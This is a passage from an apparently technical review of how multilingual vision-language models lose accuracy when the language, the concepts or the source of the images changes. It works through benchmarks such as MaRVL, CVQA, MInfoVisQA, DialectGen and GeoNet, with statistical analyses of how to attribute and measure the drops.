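For mUNITER, the first bracket is 16.0 and the last is 4.5, but nobody has measured the middle two. If both lie between 4.5 and 16.0, language's share is between 8.3 and 12.2 points. The figure of 10.25 comes from counting concepts and photographs as one player, so splitting them into two could change language's share by up to about two points with no change in the model's behavior.

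### Allowing for the chance level

A common correction for guessing assumes that a model answers some share k of the items correctly without guessing and guesses the rest. Accuracy A is then k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2A − 1. For mUNITER, k is 44.4% on NLVR2 in English, 12.4% on NLVR2 in Chinese, 22.6% on MaRVL in English and 13.6% on MaRVL in Chinese. The conversion doubles every drop, including the interaction, so on its own it doesn't change the proportions.

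Multiplying the effects of the shifts may be a better way to combine them. To know an answer, a model has to understand the sentence and recognise what is in the pictures. If these fail independently, the share of known answers that survives both shifts should be the product of the shares that survive each one. For mUNITER, switching to Chinese left 28% of the known answers and switching the content left 51%. Multiplying the original 44.4% of known answers by both shares gives 6.3%, or an accuracy of 53.2%. The actual accuracy was 56.8%. For xUNITER, the same calculation predicts 54.4%, and the actual accuracy was 55.0%. Multiplication thus accounts for nearly all of xUNITER's interaction and about two thirds of mUNITER's.

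Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so one can also compute the Shapley shares from the logarithm of k. Language then accounts for 75% of mUNITER's drop and content for 25%, compared with 67% and 33% in accuracy points. For xUNITER, language's share rises from 70% to 73% and depends much less on whether language or content is changed first. The two orders give 69% and 77% on the logarithmic scale, compared with 52% and 88% in accuracy points.

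The ordinary logit, ln(A/(1 − A)), a common scale for percentages, doesn't help here because it has no floor at 50% and is nearly a straight line between 50% and 73%. On this scale, language accounts for 65% of mUNITER's drop, almost the same share as in plain accuracy.

The logarithmic scale magnifies small differences near the chance level, where scores are least reliable, and it can't be used if a model scores 50% or less. Still, language gets the larger share of the gap for both models on every scale tried here.

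### Sampling error when four items share a statement

Each of the four scores is based on about 1,000 items but only about 250 statements, since each statement comes with four pairs of photographs. If the items were independent, the standard error of mUNITER's 56.2% would be √(0.562 × 0.438 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. But a model that misreads a statement may get several of that statement's items wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that groups of related questions need a clustered standard error, which counts a group as one observation if its results always agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

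Kish's design effect, a formula from survey statistics, gives the size of the correction. *GYROval* (2026) describes it as 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. The variance grows by this factor, which is 1 + 3ρ with four items per statement. The standard error of 1.6 points would become 1.8 if ρ were 0.1. If ρ were 1, the test would in effect have only 250 items, and the standard error would be 3.1.

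The published scores don't include ρ, but consistency gives some indication of it. If mUNITER's four answers to each statement were independent, its 72.2% accuracy on the English NLVR2 items would imply a consistency of 27.2%. Its actual consistency was 33.2%, which suggests a mild positive correlation, around 0.1 under a standard model of clustered answers. On the same items in Chinese, independence would imply a consistency of 10.0%, but mUNITER reached only 6.8%.

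A model that gives the same answer regardless of the photographs always gets exactly two of the four pairs right. Results that offset each other like this make ρ negative, so the clustering reduces the sampling error. A standard error of about 1.6 points is therefore a fair estimate for all four scores.

The interaction combines four scores, so its standard error is about 3.2 points if the errors are independent. mUNITER's interaction of 11.5 points is more than three standard errors from zero, but xUNITER's, at 6.5, is only about two. The gap between the language and content shares has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.6 points for mUNITER and 2.8 to 11.8 for xUNITER. Language probably lowered these models' scores more than content did, but the difference could be small or large.

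By the same reasoning, each share has a standard error of about 1.6 points. However, the English and Chinese versions of an item have the same photographs and right answer, so a model may tend to succeed or fail on both. If it does, the standard error is smaller for language's share and larger for content's share.

Grouping by statement may also be too fine, because different statements about one concept reuse some of the same photographs. Each writer's set of eight came from a pool of about twelve. MaRVL has about 11 Chinese items per concept, so if items about the same concept had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would be 2.2 points. None of these figures accounts for how the results would vary with another language or translator, which matters more for any general conclusion.

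A model's answers to individual items could give better estimates than these approximations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a random-effects model for several language models' scores on the same questions. It estimates how much of the variation comes from the questions and extends to grouped questions.

For small subsets, such as the MaRVL items on a single topic, even a clustered standard error may be misleading. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, it uses a Bayesian model in which each group has its own accuracy, which varies around an overall accuracy.

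### Estimating conditions that nobody has tested

In most applications nobody can build each condition separately, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the missing scores by reweighting the data they have. For example, to estimate the score if only patients' ages changed, they give more weight to the original patients whose ages are common in the new population. They get the weights from a classifier trained to tell the two populations apart.

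In one test, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the American Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South. They had deliberately removed some older patients from the training data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 increase in error, or 29.5%, to age. When they added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

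The method rests on three assumptions, and a test like MaRVL strains all of them:

- The researcher knows which variables influence which, and has observed them all. Zhang and colleagues show that the same loss of accuracy can deserve opposite explanations depending on whether X causes Y or Y causes X, and the data alone generally can't settle which it is.
- The parts can change independently of each other.
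- Everything that occurs in the new data also occurs, however rarely, in the original data. Otherwise there is nothing to reweight.

The first assumption is the least troublesome for MaRVL because the order of construction is documented. People chose a concept, then chose photographs of it, and then wrote a statement. An image-source shift therefore changes the distribution of photographs while the concept stays fixed. This also explains why the eight-condition design is incomplete, since a local festival has no familiar distribution of photographs to switch back to.

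The third assumption fails because no reweighting of English sentences about dogs and acorns can produce a Tamil sentence about jallikattu. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by having translators create the missing conditions. They measured all four scores directly, so one can average them with Shapley's method without reweighting.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach to data that only partly overlap. They compare the two datasets on the examples that could plausibly have come from either. Let P be the training distribution, Q the new one, and S a "shared" distribution concentrated where both are common. In their preferred version, an example x gets a weight in S proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is small if either dataset rarely contains it. Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the model's average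 error on examples like x in each dataset. The total increase in error is then the sum of three terms:

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P] | Shared examples are harder than the training data as a whole |
| E_S[R_Q − R_P] | The model does worse in the new data on the same kind of example |
| E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q] | Examples that are rare or absent in training are harder than the shared ones |

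Their experiments with census data show how each term can be used. A model trained in West Virginia to predict employment was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The middle term was large, which suggested that a variable was missing. They had left out education, and including it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone, the last term was the largest, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included a few older people, the first term was larger, and giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

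In this method, x can be any feature of the input, not just the whole input, and for MaRVL an obvious choice is the concept. With both tests in English, the middle term would compare scores on the same concepts, such as basketball or drums, across the two sets of photographs. The last term would capture the extra difficulty of concepts that NLVR2 lacks or hardly covers. This would partly separate the effect of concepts from that of photographs without requiring, for example, photographs of a festival in a country that doesn't celebrate it.

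The result would still be approximate. The middle term would include any difference in how hard the statements are, and it would apply only to the concepts that both tests cover, which may be few. Other formulas for S are also possible, though Cai and colleagues found that the choice made little difference to their conclusions. They also warn that the split between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

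A larger problem is the choice of features. Cai and colleagues examined a method for satellite images that trains a model to represent old and new pictures so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. Less of the model's error came from unfamiliar features than with ordinary training, and more came from a changed relation between features and labels, but the model performed no better overall. Something similar could happen with MaRVL. If a model represents jallikattu the same way as a rodeo, an analysis based on the model's own features will show plenty of overlap and attribute the model's mistakes to a changed relation between features and labels, although the real cause is a concept the model never learned.

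### Interactions without a floor, and shifts left bundled

The chance level can't explain every interaction. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuLA-Bench*, tested models on long audio recordings in 16 languages and eight domains, such as news, entertainment and product reviews. The questions are open-ended, so guessing earns very little. The main part of the test has exactly 30 questions for each combination of language and domain, with the same mix of tasks. For each model they calculated a residual,

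R = A(language, domain) − A(language) − A(domain) + A(overall),

which is the amount by which a combination is easier or harder than the language and the domain would suggest separately. The same formula applied to mUNITER's four scores gives residuals of plus or minus 2.9 points, a quarter of the interaction calculated above.

Averaged over eight models, the residual for Vietnamese was +14.2 points in entertainment and −13.3 in product reviews, where the residual for Chinese was −16.4. A single difficulty figure for Vietnamese would therefore be off by more than 13 points in either domain. The residual also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 14 points for Vietnamese product reviews, as large as the average effect.

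The recordings differ between languages, so these residuals don't isolate the effect of language as a translation does. The Vietnamese product reviews, for example, might have poor sound or fast speakers. The sample is also small. With thirty questions, a model that gets 60% right has a standard error of about 9 points, and averaging over models doesn't remove the chance variation in which questions were included. Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) to mark which residuals were distinguishable from zero.

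Many tests don't attempt even this much separation. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared nine methods for training models to work on kinds of data they haven't seen. In one task, a model uses a video's picture, sound and transcript to judge whether the speaker expresses a positive or negative feeling. The team trained models on English videos, tested them on Chinese ones, and classed the difference between the two sets as a single "cultural and language shift".

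A model with ordinary training on the English dataset CMU-MOSI was 62.8% accurate on the Chinese videos, 14.0 points below a reference model trained on Chinese videos (76.8%). The same English-trained model fell 6.7 points short of the corresponding reference on CMU-MOSEI, another set of English YouTube videos, so a gap about half as large appeared without a change of language. The datasets also differ in source, since the CMU-MOSI videos are YouTube monologues in which people review things, while the Chinese ones are clips from films, television series and variety shows. Actors may show anger differently from people reviewing films, whatever language they speak.

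Dong and colleagues partly separated the effects of concepts, images and language by removing the transcript, the sound or the picture from the Chinese videos. Without the transcript, the accuracy of all nine methods stayed the same or improved, by up to 3.3 points. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by up to 30.2 points, and removing the picture lowered it by up to 18.6. The models evidently got nothing useful from the Chinese text, so the change of language had made one of their three inputs useless or even harmful.

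This doesn't show that language caused the 14-point gap. Without the transcript, the model with ordinary training reached 65.9%, which is 10.9 points below the reference model, which could use Chinese text. Some of the remaining gap comes from losing the information in the transcripts, and some from differences in the voices, faces and types of video. Translating the Chinese transcripts into English would help to separate the two, as translation did for MaRVL. Separating culture from the type of video would also require clips from English-language dramas or Chinese monologue reviews, which Dong and colleagues did not include.

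## Tests that ask the same question in several languages

The hand translations of MaRVL and NLVR2 are examples of a paired design, in which the picture and the correct answer stay the same and only the language of the text changes. Researchers can then compare a model's answers item by item. In the notation of the previous section, this comparison estimates A(c, i, 0) − A(c, i, 1), the drop in performance from a language-variety shift for one set of concepts and photographs.

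Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions in English and Hindi, and gets 150 right only in English and 50 right only in Hindi. Its accuracy is (150 − 50)/1,000, or 10 points, lower in Hindi, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be about 2.2 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired data of this kind, uses only the 200 questions that the model got right in just one language.

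Most paired tests use a single set of pictures, so they can't reveal an interaction like the one found by translating NLVR2 into Chinese.

### English and the local language in CVQA

*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,374 multiple-choice questions about 5,239 pictures from 30 countries. Fluent speakers who knew the local culture chose the pictures, wrote each question in one of 31 languages with one right and three wrong options, and translated it into English by hand. The team then tested models, all of them now out of date, on the original and English versions.

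| Model | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 49.0% | 31.9% | −17.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 49.6% | 35.5% | −14.1 |
| CLIP | 42.7% | 30.6% | −12.1 |
| M-CLIP | 38.0% | 33.7% | −4.3 |
| mBLIP (mT0) | 31.3% | 30.9% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 74.3% | −1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.9% | 68.5% | +1.6 |

Guessing scores 25%, so mBLIP's score had little room to fall. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores had much more room to fall, but they hardly dropped on average. By 2024, then, the language of the question already made little difference to the best commercial models' scores on this test, at least when averaged over all the languages.

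The drop in score between the English and local-language versions of the same questions is easier to interpret than a difference between regions. In English, LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.7% on the Brazilian questions and 40% on the Mongolian ones, but Romero and colleagues warn that some regions' questions are simpler than others. CVQA also has no comparable set of questions about English-speaking culture, so it can't measure how much unfamiliar content lowers scores.

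### Translating the instructions or the evidence

Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues (2025) reused CVQA in *M4-RAG*, a study of models that receive background text along with a question, as they would from a search system. They also used WorldCuisines, a set of 60,000 questions about food that exist in parallel in 30 languages and dialects. In one experiment they translated the instructions that surround the question, and in another they translated the evidence, a passage that helps to answer it.

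| Model | Test | English instructions | Translated instructions | English evidence | Translated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | CVQA | 74.3% | 73.9% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | WorldCuisines | 66.2% | 66.2% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | CVQA | 73.5% | 71.2% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | WorldCuisines | 65.1% | 62.7% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
| Pangea 7B | CVQA | 49.0% | 45.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% |
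| Pangea 7B | WorldCuisines | 47.1% | 36.5% | 61.8% | 47.3% |

Translating the evidence lowered scores more than translating the instructions did, for all eleven models on both tests. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that using evidence in another language is a deeper problem than following instructions in it. They describe the evidence condition as having all information in the target language, so its drop may include the effect of translated instructions. Subtracting that effect still leaves a drop in every case, though it is under one point for about half the models on CVQA.

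Losses were much larger than average in languages with little training data. Qwen2.5-VL 32B's score on CVQA fell by 5 points overall when the evidence was in the local language, but by as much as 32.4% in low-resource languages. Pangea's results are also surprising, because its developers trained it on multilingual and multicultural data.

The near-perfect scores on CVQA with English evidence result from how that evidence was made. CVQA has no reference passages, so the team showed a model the correct answer and had it write a caption for each picture. The condition therefore mostly tests whether a model can find an answer in a passage and match it to one of the options. The language of a passage also made a difference in text-only research. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) varied only that language, and blinded human judges preferred the answers based on higher-resource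 languages in 61.6% of decisive comparisons.

### Science questions in six Indian languages

Swastik R's audit, *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning*, first appeared in March 2026. Unlike CVQA, which uses local pictures, it takes 980 questions about diagrams, charts and other pictures from three English-language tests of mathematics and science. Swastik R used the program IndicTrans2 to translate the questions and answer options into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada, and left the pictures unchanged.

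| Model | English | Hindi | Tamil | Mean of six Indian languages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.9% | 44.1% | 41.1% | 40.0% | 24.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 40.5% | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 44.6% | 40.5% | 43.2% | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.8% | 42.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.3% | 34.2% | 28.7% | 30.5% | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.3% | 34.1% | 34.2% | 34.8% | 15.5 |
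| InternVL2.5-8B | 45.6% | 29.8% | 22.3% | 25.2% | 20.4 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 42.0% | 33.6% | 14.9% | 20.2% | 21.9 |

Every model scored significantly lower in every Indian language than in English (McNemar's test). Qwen3-VL-30B had the best English score but came fourth in the Indian languages, so someone choosing a model for an Indian user from English scores alone would have chosen the wrong one.

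Swastik R does not attribute these drops to language alone, since several other things change with it, including translation quality. A language model that checked 300 of the translated questions found a major error or omission in 19%, though no native speaker has confirmed these judgements. In one Hindi item, "What is the mean of the numbers?" had become a question about their meaning. A Tamil geometry problem had lost its final sentence, which contained the question. By a rough calculation, such errors would account for about 5 points of GPT-4o's 11.3-point drop if every one turned a normal item into a guess.

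The scoring program may also have exaggerated the drops for the five models that ran on outside servers. For 114 of the mathematics questions, it compared the model's choice with the English wording of the right option. Translation usually changed that wording, so the program could credit all 114 items in English but only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. This could add up to 9.2 points to a model's drop. Gemma's drop is only 9.8 points, and it scored 2.7 points higher in the Indian languages on the science questions from ScienceQA. Its true loss may therefore be close to zero, although the 9.2-point figure assumes that it answered all the affected items correctly in English.

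The problem with Aya Vision was instead that the scoring program could find no answer in 54.3% of its responses in the Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada), compared with 9.1% in English. The program counted missing answers as wrong, and Aya lost 13.2 points more in the Dravidian languages than in the other three. When Swastik R counted missing answers as guesses, the difference shrank to 4.1 points.

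Training exposure probably matters as well. Hindi is the only one of the six languages that Aya's developers list among those they trained it for, and Aya scored highest in Hindi by a wide margin. Script is a weaker explanation, because Marathi uses the same script as Hindi, but Aya scored 8.5 points lower in it. Over all eight models, the average difference between the two languages was 3.0 points.

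The effect of tokenisation is harder to isolate. Models read text as tokens, pieces of words from a fixed list, and words in a poorly covered language break into more and shorter pieces. In *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual*, De Curtò, Liz and de Zarzà (2026) compared two multilingual versions of CLIP. They measured how far the parts of a picture that matched a word in another language overlapped with those that matched the English word. The larger version showed more overlap for Arabic but less for Basque and Luxembourgish. The researchers attribute the gain to better coverage of Arabic and the losses to tokenisation, which a larger model doesn't fix. The larger version also had a larger text model, so this evidence is only suggestive. But Basque and Luxembourgish both use the Latin alphabet, so an unfamiliar script can't explain their poor results.

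In the audit, 43.2% of the pictures contain English words, such as axis titles on charts. A question about one of these pictures in an Indian language is therefore a mixed-language task. The English words might help a model that understands the question poorly, or they might make the task harder because the model has to match, for example, a Tamil term with an English label.

### Translation artefacts

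A model can have trouble with even a correct translation, as it did with the machine-translated Korean questions. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) showed this in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, using a text task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They trained RoBERTa, an English model, once on ordinary English sentences and once on the same sentences machine-translated into Finnish and back. Training on the back-translated sentences raised average accuracy from 77.7% to 82.3% on test items machine-translated into English.

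To check whether the altered sentences were better training material in general, the team had Spanish speakers write 2,490 new items. A multilingual model scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals after ordinary training and 80.8% after training on the altered sentences, so they gave no general benefit. On professional English translations of the new items, training on the altered sentences again raised RoBERTa's score, by 1.8 points.

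Artetxe and colleagues trace much of the effect to shared words. Models had learned that one sentence tends to follow from another if the two share many words. Translators often work on the two sentences separately and choose different words for the same thing, which removes this clue. Something similar could happen in a visual test when a question and its answer options are translated separately.

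*Translation Deserves Better* repeats the training experiment with questions about pictures. Models scored higher on each kind of question when they had trained on similar text. Training on English that had been translated into German and back raised the average score from 51.8% to 53.1% on questions machine-translated from seven languages, but lowered it from 56.9% to 55.1% on the original English questions.

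Models with ordinary training scored 50.4% on English questions that had been translated into German and back, slightly below the 51.8% for the other languages. The questions in those languages had also been translated twice, out of English by people and back into English by a machine. Translation could therefore account for the whole gap between English and the other languages on this test.

Translation artefacts bias the results of CVQA and the Indian audit in opposite directions. CVQA's English questions are translations, so its English scores may be a little too low. This could be why Gemini 1.5 Flash did better in the local languages, and perhaps why GPT-4V lost accuracy on MaRVL when the text was translated into English. In the audit, the Indian-language questions are the translations, so the drops it reports are probably too large.

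### Why the shared picture does not close the gap

A picture might help a model with a question it only partly understands, since the picture is the same in any language. Swastik R tested how much Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on the pictures by removing them. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points in English and by 4.9 to 9.7 points in the Indian languages, but many of the English responses without a picture were refusals. Among responses with a usable answer, the loss was 7.3 points in English and 3.8 to 11.2 in the Indian languages, so the larger overall drop in English is weak evidence that the model used the pictures more in that language.

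Attention measurements in another model also suggest that it uses much the same parts of an image whatever the language. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how InternVL3.5-14B distributed its attention across each of 100 pictures when given the same question in ten languages. The average similarity between two languages was 0.95, where 1 means identical proportions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because attention values are never negative, which raises the measure even for unrelated patterns.

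In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) propose that the picture becomes useful too late in the model's processing, which runs through a series of layers. In LLaVA-1.5, text in other languages already resembled English text in the first five layers, while the parts of the model that carry the picture didn't correspond to recognisable object names until after layer 20. Replacing the picture with random noise hardly changed how the early layers processed the text. The model seems to convert the question into something like English before the picture can help.

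The team then trained the early layers to represent objects sooner. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on xMMMU, a multilingual test of expert knowledge, from 32.2% to 35.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning on multilingual captions raised it to 33.4%. Representing objects too late may be part of the problem, but LLaVA-1.5 is an old model and its scores are low in every language, including English.

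### Language inside the picture

The images in a test can also contain text, in signs, labels and tables. In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the language of this text separately from the language of the question. They started with 87 charts and 41 tables, each with one question, and redrew them with labels in 24 languages while keeping the numbers and layout. In one condition, the question stays in English (or Chinese) while the language of the chart changes. In another, the chart, question and answer are all in the same language.

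All 25 models did worse on English questions when the chart was in another language. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, answered "Winter" correctly for an English chart but answered "Autumn" for a Japanese copy with the same data. The last column below shows the average of the published scores for the 23 languages other than English.

| Model | Chart and question in English | Question in English, chart in another language | Chart and question both in another language |
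|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 86.7% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 82.8% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.3% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2% | 54.2% | 64.0% |
| Chart-R1 | 58.6% | 40.8% | 48.9% |

Changing the language of the chart lowered GPT-6-Astra's score by about 4 points, and changing the question to match lowered it no further. Qwen3.5-397B scored almost 10 points higher when both the chart and the question were in the other language than when only the chart was. It could evidently read most of these charts, and much of its difficulty was in connecting an English question to foreign labels. The effects of the two changes are therefore far from additive, and the chance level doesn't explain this here because the questions are open-ended.

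Even on questions whose answer is the same in every language, such as a number, GPT-6-Astra lost 3.0 points and MiniMax-M3 lost 11.2 when only the chart's language changed, so having to translate the answer doesn't fully explain the drop either. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators*, also varied the language of the context and the question. Models had more trouble matching things in a picture to their described attributes when the two languages came from different families or used different scripts.

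The benchmark has only 128 questions, so small differences between models mean little. Gemini's 1.5-point loss amounts to about two questions. The two people who reviewed the translations were native Chinese speakers and relied on translation tools for most other languages, so some errors probably remain. Several models scored lowest in Telugu, but the benchmark can't show whether the cause is the models, the translations or the way the labels were drawn.

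### Dialect

*DialectGen* (Zhou, An and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of prompts to test programs that generate images or video. The prompts in a pair are in different dialects but differ only in one word, such as "eggplant" in standard American English and "brinjal" in Indian English. The team discarded words with no American equivalent, so the concept stays the same within each pair. Two speakers of the dialect then had to agree that the prompts meant the same and that the dialect version was unambiguous.

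Outputs from the American and dialect prompts were both scored against the American prompt, and the loss was expressed as a share of the American score. With short prompts, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 lost 19.2% and the video model Wan 2.1 lost 47.3%. Longer prompts gave more context and reduced the losses to 11.0% and 31.9%. The loss also varied widely by dialect. With short prompts, gpt-image-1 lost 5.2% in British English but 26.5% in Indian English.

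Zhou and colleagues repaired most of this by retraining only the part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that processes the prompt. The model's scores in five dialects rose to about its American English level, with almost no loss in American English. Evidently the model could already draw the objects but had not linked the dialect words to them.

DialectGen tests image generation, not question answering, so its percentages don't apply to a test like MaRVL. If a model doesn't know the word "brinjal", it may work out the meaning when a question comes with a photograph of the vegetable, but it gets no such help when it has to draw one.

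### Whether answers should be the same in every language

If a model's answer changes between languages, paired tests count the new answer as a mistake when it doesn't match the reference. In *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey*, Manea and Libovický (2025) call the underlying goal language neutrality, which means that a model should represent the same concept the same way in every language. They contrast it with cultural awareness, which may require different answers to the same question. About two thirds of the 23 benchmarks they reviewed rely on translation and so favour neutrality.

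The case for neutrality is strongest for facts. Facts about the Eiffel Tower don't depend on the language of the question, so it is unfair if Tamil speakers get worse answers about it than speakers of other languages. Neutrality is also much easier to measure than cultural awareness, because the test items can be identical. Tests of cultural awareness need different pictures and questions for each culture, so their scores are not directly comparable across languages.

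The opposing argument is that translated tests carry over one culture's pictures and assumptions. A question about a typical family meal might call for a Thanksgiving turkey in the United States and miso soup in Japan, and a model that answered "turkey" everywhere would be consistent but unhelpful. But Manea and Libovický acknowledge that a model that adapts its answers to each culture can fall into stereotypes, for instance by showing a region only through its traditions.

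For the tests in this section, the two goals conflict less than this suggests. A model needs cultural knowledge to recognise bull-taming in a photograph, but whether more than two players are taking part doesn't depend on who asks, so the answer should be the same in Tamil and English. Giving the same answer in every language isn't enough, however. Across the audit's seven languages, 78.3% of Qwen3-VL-30B's usable responses matched its most common answer to the question, yet it had the largest drop in accuracy.

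The conflict is real for questions that don't specify a setting, like the one about the family meal. For these questions, the language is a poor guide to what the user wants. People in Mexico and Spain both ask in Spanish but may expect different breakfasts, which is why CVQA keeps the two countries' questions separate. A model that adapted only to the language would give both users the same answer.

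## Comparisons of photographs from different places and datasets

Researchers can keep a test's labels or questions and replace its photographs with ones from another place or dataset. If the concepts and the language are familiar, this comparison estimates A(0, 0, 0) − A(0, 1, 0), the drop from an image-source shift alone. In the simplest of these studies, a model classifies pictures using a fixed list of English labels, so language hardly matters.

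### The same labels in the United States and Asia

*GeoNet* (Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, 2023) compares geotagged Flickr photographs from the United States and Asia. One part of the dataset covers 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and railway stations, and another covers 600 kinds of object, such as candles and brooms. Each object category needed at least 20 photographs from each region, to exclude things like Bengal tigers and bald eagles, which live in only one region.

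The team trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs from one region and tested it on photographs from both. The table gives the share of photographs for which its top guess was right.

| Task | Trained on | US photographs | Asian photographs | Loss away from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | US | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.08 |
| Scenes | Asia | 21.03% | 49.63% | 28.60 |
| Objects | US | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.37 |
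| Objects | Asia | 40.43% | 60.37% | 19.94 |

The US-trained model lost about 20 points on both tasks, and on scenes from Africa it scored only 32.2%.

Some of the loss could arise because the Asian photographs are harder for any model, but that can't explain all of it. If it did, the models trained on Asian photographs would have done better on US photographs than on Asian ones, whereas they lost at least as much as the US models did. Averaging the losses in the two directions cancels any constant difference in difficulty and gives 24.3 points for scenes and 19.7 for objects. The figure for scenes is rougher, because the Asian training photographs were labelled from Flickr users' tags, while the US ones were labelled by hand.

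GeoNet's Asian photographs aren't necessarily ones that local people would choose. Flickr's users are mostly American, so visitors presumably took some of the pictures. Japan, India, Korea, China and Taiwan account for a large share of the Asian photographs. In MaRVL, native speakers chose the photographs, which could make its image-source shift larger than GeoNet's.

### Context, design and prior shift

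Kalluri and colleagues explain the losses by splitting up the probability of finding a photograph x with the label y. This probability always equals P(x|y) · P(y), the probability of the photograph given its label times the frequency of the label. They then assume that a photograph consists entirely of a foreground f (the main objects) and a background b, and that these are independent once the label is known. The result is

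P(x, y) = P(b|y) · P(f|y) · P(y).

Each factor can differ between regions:

| Factor | Name of the change | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(b\|y) | Context shift | The surroundings of the same kind of thing | Running tracks |
| P(f\|y) | Design shift | The look of the thing itself | Mailboxes, castles |
| P(y) | Prior shift | How common the category is | Baseball stadiums in the US, monasteries in Asia |

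The independence assumption is convenient but doubtful. A mailbox on a post usually stands beside a lawn or a road, while a mailbox set into a wall is often in a hallway. The type of mailbox therefore helps to predict the background, even though both types are labelled "mailbox".

This problem affects only the division between context and design, neither of which Kalluri and colleagues quantified. They used an object detector to separate foregrounds from backgrounds and plotted the classifier's features for each. The features of US and Asian photographs overlapped little in both plots. However, the detector was trained on COCO, a collection of mostly American photographs, so it may have separated foregrounds from backgrounds less well in the Asian photographs.

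They also compared groups of objects. Accuracy fell least for food, such as bottled water and ice cream, which makes sense if it looks much the same everywhere. It fell much more for animals, although a species hardly varies in appearance between continents. The team attributes this to differences in habitat and weather, which is plausible, but the groups also differ in other ways, such as how easily a model confuses their members.

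Context and design shifts are both kinds of image-source shift, while prior shift is part of concept-distribution shift. Whether an object counts as an unusual design or a new concept depends on the list of labels. A siheyuan is a house of unusual design if it is labelled "house", but a new concept if it has its own label. GeoNet uses the same labels for both regions, so it counts some differences as differences in appearance that MaRVL would count as differences in concept.

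### Taking class frequency out of the gap

The two regions' photographs differ greatly in what they show. Only 62 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories rank in the top 200 by number of photographs in both regions. To estimate how much such differences contribute to the gap, the team made a balanced version of GeoNet with about 200 to 300 photographs per category. The table shows how the US-trained model did.

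| Task | Version | US photographs | Asian photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Original | 56.35% | 36.27% | 20.08 |
| Scenes | Balanced | 55.52% | 42.60% | 12.92 |
| Objects | Original | 56.35% | 36.98% | 19.37 |
| Objects | Balanced | 52.72% | 37.30% | 15.42 |

Balancing removed about 36% of the gap for scenes and 20% for objects. The remaining gaps, 12.9 points for scenes and 15.4 for objects, come mostly from how the same categories look in the two regions. This comparison comes closest to separating concept frequency from image appearance, because the labels are the same in both regions, there is no text to translate, and little besides the pictures can differ once the categories are about equally common. The calculation also doesn't need the independence assumption, because P(x, y) = P(x|y) · P(y) always holds.

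The percentages are still rough. The team had to drop about a quarter of the categories because they had too few photographs, which left the model with fewer wrong answers to choose from and less training data. The two gaps also shrank in different ways. For scenes, accuracy on Asian photographs rose by 6.3 points. For objects, it rose by only 0.3 points, while accuracy on US photographs fell by 3.6. The object model may have benefited earlier on US photographs from knowing what is common in America, or the smaller training set may have hurt it.

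As with language and content in MaRVL, the share attributed to each difference could depend on which one is removed first. The team could remove only the difference in frequency, so its share if appearance were already equalised is unknown. GeoNet also can't show the effect of a concept that is absent from the training data, such as jallikattu, because every category had to exist in both regions.

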